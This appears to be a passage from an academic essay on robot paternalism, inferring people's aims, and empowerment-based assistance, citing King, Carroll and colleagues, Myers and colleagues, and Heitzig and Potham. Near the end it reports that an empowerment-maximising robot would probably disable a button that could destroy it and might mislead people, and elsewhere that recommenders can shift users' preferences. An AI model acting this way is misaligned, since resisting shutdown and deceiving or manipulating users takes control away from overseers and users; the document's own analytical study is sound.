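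London and Heidari think it is justified paternalism for a system to hold an owner to a restriction she accepted earlier. They consider this permissible because the owner sets up the restriction herself, it concerns specific behaviour that she can foresee, and it is limited in duration and extent. Ho thinks that interference an owner has accepted isn't paternalism at all. The substantive question is whether the owner's consent still holds when she later wants to withdraw it.

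A smoker might tell her robot, "For the next 30 days, if I ask for cigarettes after nine in the evening, wait 20 minutes. If I ask again, bring them." If she cancels this rule, the cancellation takes effect the next morning. The rule applies to a specific behaviour, has an end date, and lets the robot delay her request but never refuse it. If her doctor wrote the rule and she merely failed to object, it would lack the consent that justifies it.

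The trigger can still fail, since an arithmetic test may lock out a sober person who is bad at arithmetic and let through a drunk person who is good at it. The more a robot relies on an indirect sign of incapacity, the more it needs an exception that the person can use without passing the test.

### Undoing, explaining and insisting

If nobody consented in advance, the robot should at least choose an action that the person can undo. Setting a second heart pill aside is better than destroying it. But if she can't stand, she can't get the pill back from a high shelf unless the robot brings it when she tells it to.

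If the robot explains itself, she has something to dispute, as did the man whose robot refused to walk off the table. Andriella and colleagues suggest that letting people guide or validate a robot's adaptation at key points can help preserve their autonomy. They acknowledge that this slows the robot down and that people can give contradictory feedback.

A *right to insist* goes further. Once the robot has warned her of the risk and she repeats the order, it complies. This follows from soft paternalism, which lets the man cross the bridge once he knows it is dangerous. The right wouldn't cover orders that put other people at risk, or people who can't understand the warning.

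Giving people this right often costs less than refusing their orders. Suppose the costs are those in the solicitor's letter, and the robot suspects 100 orders, 30 of which are mistakes. Refusing them all means refusing 70 sound orders, which costs 700. If the robot warns her each time instead, and she withdraws 24 of the mistakes and none of the sound orders, the warnings cost 100 and the six remaining mistakes cost 120, for a total of 220.

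The comparison reverses if 97 of the 100 orders are mistakes. Refusing them all does only 30 units of harm, while warning her and then complying does about 490, if she again withdraws four fifths of the mistakes. Anyone who defends the right to insist in that case has to say that the decision is hers even though she is almost certainly wrong. That is easy to accept for a second cup of coffee, but many people who value autonomy would want the robot to wait until a pharmacist has spoken to her before it brings a second heart pill.

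### Rules for two language models

Two developers of language models have published rules that bear on the same conflict. In its January 2026 constitution for the model Claude, Anthropic recognises a user's right to make decisions about her own life and tells the model to give weight to her long-term flourishing. Reliance on the model is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

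In the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which it has since revised several times, OpenAI told the model to point out briefly and respectfully when a conversation seemed to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and to respect her decision once she understood the concern. This rule is close to a right to insist, and it treats her long-term interest as a reason for the model to speak up. Anthropic's wording makes her welfare one of the things the model weighs, which leaves it more room to hold back. Both companies are more protective about suicide and self-harm.

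A refusal to help would take more away from a person whose robot arm is her only way to pick up a glass than from a chatbot user, who is usually free to look elsewhere.

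## Presumptuousness about what a person wants

A robot that never interferes with a person's choices still has to guess what she wants, for example when it decides which drink to offer her. In *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, the philosopher Owen King (2019) argues that even a correct guess can be objectionable because of the reasoning behind it. He calls a guess about a person's aim *presumptuous* if it rests mainly on the information that she has some characteristic and that most people with that characteristic have that aim.

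### How Celina gets a job

King's main example is Celina, who has applied to a programme that finds students part-time work at her university. The available jobs are selling university merchandise at events, checking permits in car parks, and doing office work for the philosophy department. Celina ends up selling merchandise, and King imagines three ways this could happen.

- *Celina chooses.* Friends tell her they enjoyed the sales job, and she likes the idea of going to different events. The car parks sound dull, and she has heard that philosophers are insufferable.
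- *Her parents choose.* The letter comes while she is travelling and they can't reach her. They know that she thrives on new experiences and has often felt uncomfortable when she had to be assertive, so they pick the sales job.
- *The administrator chooses.* He saves time by not sending letters. He rules out the car parks because he thinks most women aren't assertive enough, and decides from her photograph that a cheerful, attractive young woman will enjoy the attention at events.

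In all three versions, Celina gets the job she would have picked. Her parents and the administrator both decided without asking her, so if one decision was paternalistic, so was the other, yet the administrator's seems worse. King then changes the story so that Celina becomes confident and assertive on her travels and would now prefer the car parks. Her parents and the administrator are now equally wrong, but her parents' mistake still seems reasonable because they relied on what they knew about her.

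The administrator's beliefs about women are dubious in themselves, so the example doesn't test the idea well. King's other example avoids this problem. Sara has just bought a swimsuit, a towel, sunglasses and a shampoo that removes chlorine. Suppose most women of her age and income who buy these things plan to visit an outdoor pool within two weeks. It would be presumptuous to conclude from this that Sara does too. But someone could reach the same conclusion by asking what the items are for. Swimsuits are for swimming, sunglasses are for being outside, and only a chlorinated pool explains the shampoo.

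King calls reasoning from similar people the *statistical stance*. Asking which aims would explain Sara's purchases is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. King accepts that the statistical stance might be more accurate, but he objects that it treats her as an instance of a pattern and not as an individual. Few people would mind a shop guessing that Sara is going swimming, so the wrong must be slight when the matter is trivial. King also regards presumptuousness as a fairly minor fault in everyday life, and worries mainly about machines that are constantly presumptuous.

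### Wanting to be outdoors

A guess about someone's aim can also be *over-specific*. In one of King's examples, a man wants to do something outdoors on a sunny Saturday. A friend asks if he wants to go water-skiing, and he says yes. He watches a video about it and gets excited. Half an hour later she suggests a hike instead, and he is disappointed, although he would have been just as keen if she had suggested the hike first.

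If the friend concludes from his first answer that he wanted to water-ski, she is mistaken, but she will see no sign of it. People usually accept an offer that satisfies a more general aim, because they can't have "something outdoors" without doing some particular thing. King says that over-specific guesses therefore produce "no error signal". Such guesses also tend to come true, because people stick to specific plans once they have adopted them. He admits that experiments can't easily confirm this account, since what someone accepts doesn't show how specific their aim was.

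When a guess is both over-specific and presumptuous, it pushes people towards conformity. King imagines a digital assistant that suggests meals, music and routes based on what similar users liked. It can't play a genre without choosing a track, so its suggestions are nearly always more specific than what the person had in mind. When the person accepts a suggestion, their general aim becomes the specific aim that other people had.

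Suppose 40% of people who want a warm lunch would have soup if they chose for themselves. Robots offer soup to everyone because it is the most popular choice, and 90% accept because soup is warm. The next generation of robots then learns from records in which 90% of people had soup.

King's overall assessment depends on both the accuracy of a guess and the evidence behind it.

| Basis of the guess | Wrong aim | Over-specific aim | Right aim |
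|---|---|---|---|
| People like her | Treats her as a typical member of a group | Pushes her towards what others do | Can be delightful or creepy, but involves no understanding of her |
| Knowledge of her | An understandable mistake | Often good advice, since people need help making their aims specific | Real understanding |

### Starting assumptions that come from other people

A robot that infers a person's goals uses both stances. It tries to make sense of her when it works out which goals would explain her actions. But Bayes' rule also requires a starting probability for each goal, and those probabilities are usually based on other people.

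Suppose 90% of similar users prefer drink A to drink B, so the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 for A. Its new owner then does something three times as likely from a person who prefers B. The odds fall to 3 to 1, so the robot still puts the probability of A at 75%, although the only thing it has seen her do points to B. Without the data on other users, it would have put B at 75%. A second such action makes the odds even, and a third brings B to 75%.

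To check how much a conclusion depends on other people, a designer can remove them from the calculation, as here, and see whether the conclusion changes.

The robot has a good reason to use the group data, though. Among 1,000 such users, 900 prefer A and 100 prefer B. Suppose each person's first choice has a 75% chance of matching her preference. A robot that uses the group data will offer everyone A and be wrong about 100 people, while one that relies only on first choices will be wrong about 250. But all 100 of the first robot's mistakes affect people who prefer B, and the second robot would have given 75 of them the right drink.

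King allows that a presumptuous guess may be necessary when someone has to attribute an aim to a person and has no other evidence. A feeding robot has to bring the first spoonful at some speed, and the speed most people like is a sensible place to start. Guessing is harder to excuse when the robot could have asked. If people are 50 times as likely to say "I prefer B" when it is true as when it is false, a single such answer raises the probability that the person prefers B from 10% to 85%.

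Relying on a starting belief about what a person wants is also hard to excuse when the belief is too strong for her to correct easily. If 99.9% of similar users prefer A to B, she would have to act against that pattern seven times before the robot rated B as more likely.

Such a robot is most likely to misjudge people with unusual needs. Andriella and colleagues point out that robots for a broad population are often designed around an "average" user, which can hide individual differences and reproduce biases in the data. Users could choose their own settings instead, but this takes effort and disadvantages people who lack time, confidence or technical skill.

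### Guessing needs with a language model

Language models learn about people mostly from what other people have written, so they could easily guess a user's needs from her diagnosis or age. The system in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* also uses what each person says about the robot. Ten participants watched videos of the robot fetching things for a meal, then said or typed what they thought. A language model combined each person's comments with their diagnosis and background, sorted this information into categories from occupational therapy, and wrote rules for how the robot should behave. For example, if someone says she feels unsafe when the robot is on her left, a rule can make it keep further away on that side.

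Giving this feedback took participants just over six minutes on average. A traditional method, which asks people to compare pairs of settings, needed 153 comparisons, and participants completed about 41 in half an hour. Evidence about the individual can therefore be quick enough to collect that there is little reason for a robot to rely on group data alone.

Three occupational therapists reviewed the model's reasoning. They generally approved, but marked it down for a lack of foresight, such as not adjusting settings based on a diagnosis before the user had said anything. Whether such an adjustment would be presumptuous depends on what the robot infers from the diagnosis. King objects to generalisations about people's aims, but not to the kind medicine makes about their bodies. A spinal cord injury may mean that the robot should leave room for a wheelchair, but the robot can infer little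 from it about whether the person wants each movement announced.

The participants also approved of the settings the system produced for them. But they rated only those settings, so their approval doesn't rule out over-specific guesses. A man who wanted the robot to go slower would probably approve of "low" speed, but he might have been just as happy with "medium".

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from interactions with 1,000 invented users before adapting to real ones. The study concludes that learning from a population can identify common ways that preferences differ, but can't fully determine what each user wants. It most often tested differences in timing, communication style and how much the assistant did on its own initiative. This suggests that information about other people is better used to choose which questions a robot asks a new owner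 than to guess her answers.

### When acceptance counts as confirmation

A robot that learns from accepted offers may become increasingly certain of a guess that is too specific. Suppose a woman wants a hot drink each morning and doesn't mind which. Her robot offers tea because most people her age drink it, and she accepts, but she would have accepted coffee too.

The robot's model allows for only two kinds of people. Those who prefer tea accept it nine times in ten, and those who prefer coffee accept tea three times in ten. Each acceptance triples the odds that she prefers tea. After she has accepted tea on five mornings, the odds are 243 times what they were, and the robot is almost certain of a preference she doesn't have.

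The designer could add people who like both drinks equally and also accept tea nine times in ten. Five acceptances would still make a preference for coffee very unlikely. But the robot couldn't learn from them whether she prefers tea or likes both, because people of either kind accept tea equally often. To find out, the robot has to offer her coffee or let her choose from a list. King also recommends offering a list where possible, though he notes that a self-driving car has to pick one route.

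By spring, the woman may have grown used to tea and come to prefer it. The robot's guess would then be correct, but only because the robot acted on it.

### Systems that change what people want

A robot that is rewarded for satisfying people can have an incentive to change what they want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies this incentive in programs that choose which items to show a user. A program trained to maximise clicks over a long period can get more of them by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content exists for those tastes or because strong tastes produce more clicks than mild ones.

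In their simulation, a program trained this way drove users' preferences to a single point. A program that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree. When users saw random items, their preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

The researchers treated this drift under random items as a rough guide to how tastes would change without a recommender. They scored each program by how well its items suited the preferences users would have had in that case. The long-term program scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a program with a penalty for shifting preferences. The users were simulated, and the researchers note that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

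In the basic assistance game, what the person wants never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the machine's actions change it. In one example, a program can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. A program that chooses what to do by adding up Bob's own rating at each moment will convert him, because the total reaches +100 after three steps.

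Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the program learned them, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he ever lost interest. Asking him again later might not help, because he would probably say that he wanted more. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Under the same rule, the program would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

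The 2024 paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences count, such as using those they have at the start, at the end, or at each moment, or those they would have had without the machine. Each either allows harmful influence or can be so cautious that the machine does nothing. The most cautious lets the machine act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no machine, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that condition.

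Endorsement on reflection is one of the approaches that pick one set of preferences as correct. Someone has to justify that choice, and the machine may still change the person while serving those preferences, as it does with Derek. No one can tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad, because Bob's numbers would also fit someone who hates opera until she has heard enough of it to love it.

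*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, relative to how they would have developed under a baseline such as minimal intervention. When a system can't observe preferences directly, it can compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation. For example, the tea robot could offer its owner the full menu on the first of each month and check whether her choices drift towards the drink it usually serves. Its designer would still have to decide how much drift is too much, and what she would have drunk without the robot.

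### Keeping a person's options open

A robot might avoid these problems by not attributing specific aims to a person. It could instead try to increase how much the person's actions affect what happens, a goal researchers call *empowerment*. For example, it could clear the furniture out of a woman's way without guessing where she is going.

One measure of this is *mutual information*, the amount that her action reveals about the outcome. Suppose she has two buttons and presses each equally often. If each button opens a different door, her choice carries 1 bit of information about which door opens. If both buttons open the same door, her choice carries none. If each button opens its own door only three times in four and the other door otherwise, her choice carries 0.19 bits.

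*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) adds this quantity up over time:

effective empowerment = E[Σ γᵗ × I(her action at time t; a later state | the current state)].

Here I is the mutual information and γ is a discount factor. "Effective" means that the calculation uses her actual behavior, not the greatest influence she could have had. The robot learns to predict later states with and without knowing her latest action, and its reward is how much knowing that action improves the prediction.

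The paper proves a link between empowerment and what people want. If γ is close enough to 1,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward,

where e is about 2.718. Greater empowerment therefore raises the minimum reward that people can expect on average. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational, that she and the robot can reach every state, and that her possible reward functions are spread uniformly. The last assumption is itself a starting belief about what people want, and an unrealistic one, since far more people want breakfast than want it on the floor. The guarantee also covers only the average over all those goals, so it says nothing about a particular woman with a particular goal.

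Myers and colleagues first tested the method in a grid where a simulated person had to reach a goal and the robot could move blocks. With two blocks, the method eventually did about as well as an earlier empowerment method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the earlier method, which did worse than a robot that moved at random.

They then used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook together. The robot's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average scores.

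| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Inferring the reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but the robot that inferred the reward was a weak baseline. It barely beat random movement in one kitchen and did worse in the cramped room. The results therefore don't show that empowerment would beat a robot that infers rewards well. The experiments also involved no real people.

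In one game, the robot waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then followed the partner's lead by adding another to the same pot. A different pot was nearly full, and finishing that one might have produced a meal sooner.

### A fair version of empowerment

An action can have a large effect on the world without helping a person achieve anything. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure power by the goals someone can attain. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates C(g), the discounted probability that she would reach it if she had it. Her power, in bits, is

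log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. If she can reliably reach any one of four goals, she has 2 bits of power. If she has only an even chance of reaching whichever of the four she wants, she has none. Squaring C(g) gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably.

The "fair" part means that the robot gives more weight to those who have the least power when it combines different people's power. At one setting of the formula, for example, the robot is not allowed to take away a person's last choice between two options to benefit three others who also have only two options, however much they would gain.

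The measure also allows for human error. Suppose a person picks the drink she wants from a menu of k drinks with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1). Her power is then greatest when k is about exp(β) − 1, or roughly 6 drinks if β is 2. Heitzig and Potham show that the robot would sometimes ask for confirmation. With a 10% chance of error in each order and only slight impatience, it would ask once and then obey.

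Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. They expect the robot would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help for good. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs would help those people reach more of their goals.

### Where more options do not help

Both versions of empowerment rely on assumptions about the person. Myers and colleagues' robot has to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult in a home. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a model of how the world works, a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would act on each goal. They expect designers to derive the goals mostly from statistical data about people in general. The robot may therefore presume that a woman makes the same mistakes as other people, although it doesn't presume that she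 wants tea because they do.

The list of goals also matters, because the formula counts every goal equally. If the designer lists each of fifty television channels as a separate goal and reaching the bathroom as one, the robot will increase her power more by fixing the remote control than by unblocking the bathroom door. To avoid this, the designer has to judge which goals are important to people.

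Even a sensible list can include too many options. When β is 2, a woman who wants tea gets it 60% of the time from the recommended menu of six drinks, but 88% of the time from a menu of tea and coffee. The shorter menu is better for her if she nearly always wants one of those two, but the robot can't determine that without learning about her tastes.

People also choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues mention that a family with a new child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and that a robot should not discourage people from having children for that reason.

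The smoker who wants to quit has a similar problem. Suppose that with cigarettes in the house, she is certain to succeed tonight if her goal is to smoke, and has a 30% chance of succeeding if her goal is to abstain. If we leave out later effects on her health, Heitzig and Potham's sum is 1² + 0.3² = 1.09. Without cigarettes, she can't smoke and is certain to abstain, so the sum is 0² + 1² = 1. The robot keeps the cigarettes in the house because it gives the two goals equal weight.

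Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the robot weights each goal by how likely it thinks she is to have it. If it gives abstaining a weight of 0.9 and smoking a weight of 0.1, the sum is 0.18 with cigarettes in the house and 0.9 without them, so it would rather remove them. But the robot is then attributing a goal to her again. The 0.9 reflects her own wish to quit if it comes from what she said on a calm morning, but the robot is being presumptuous if it took the figure from a survey of smokers, even if she does want to quit.
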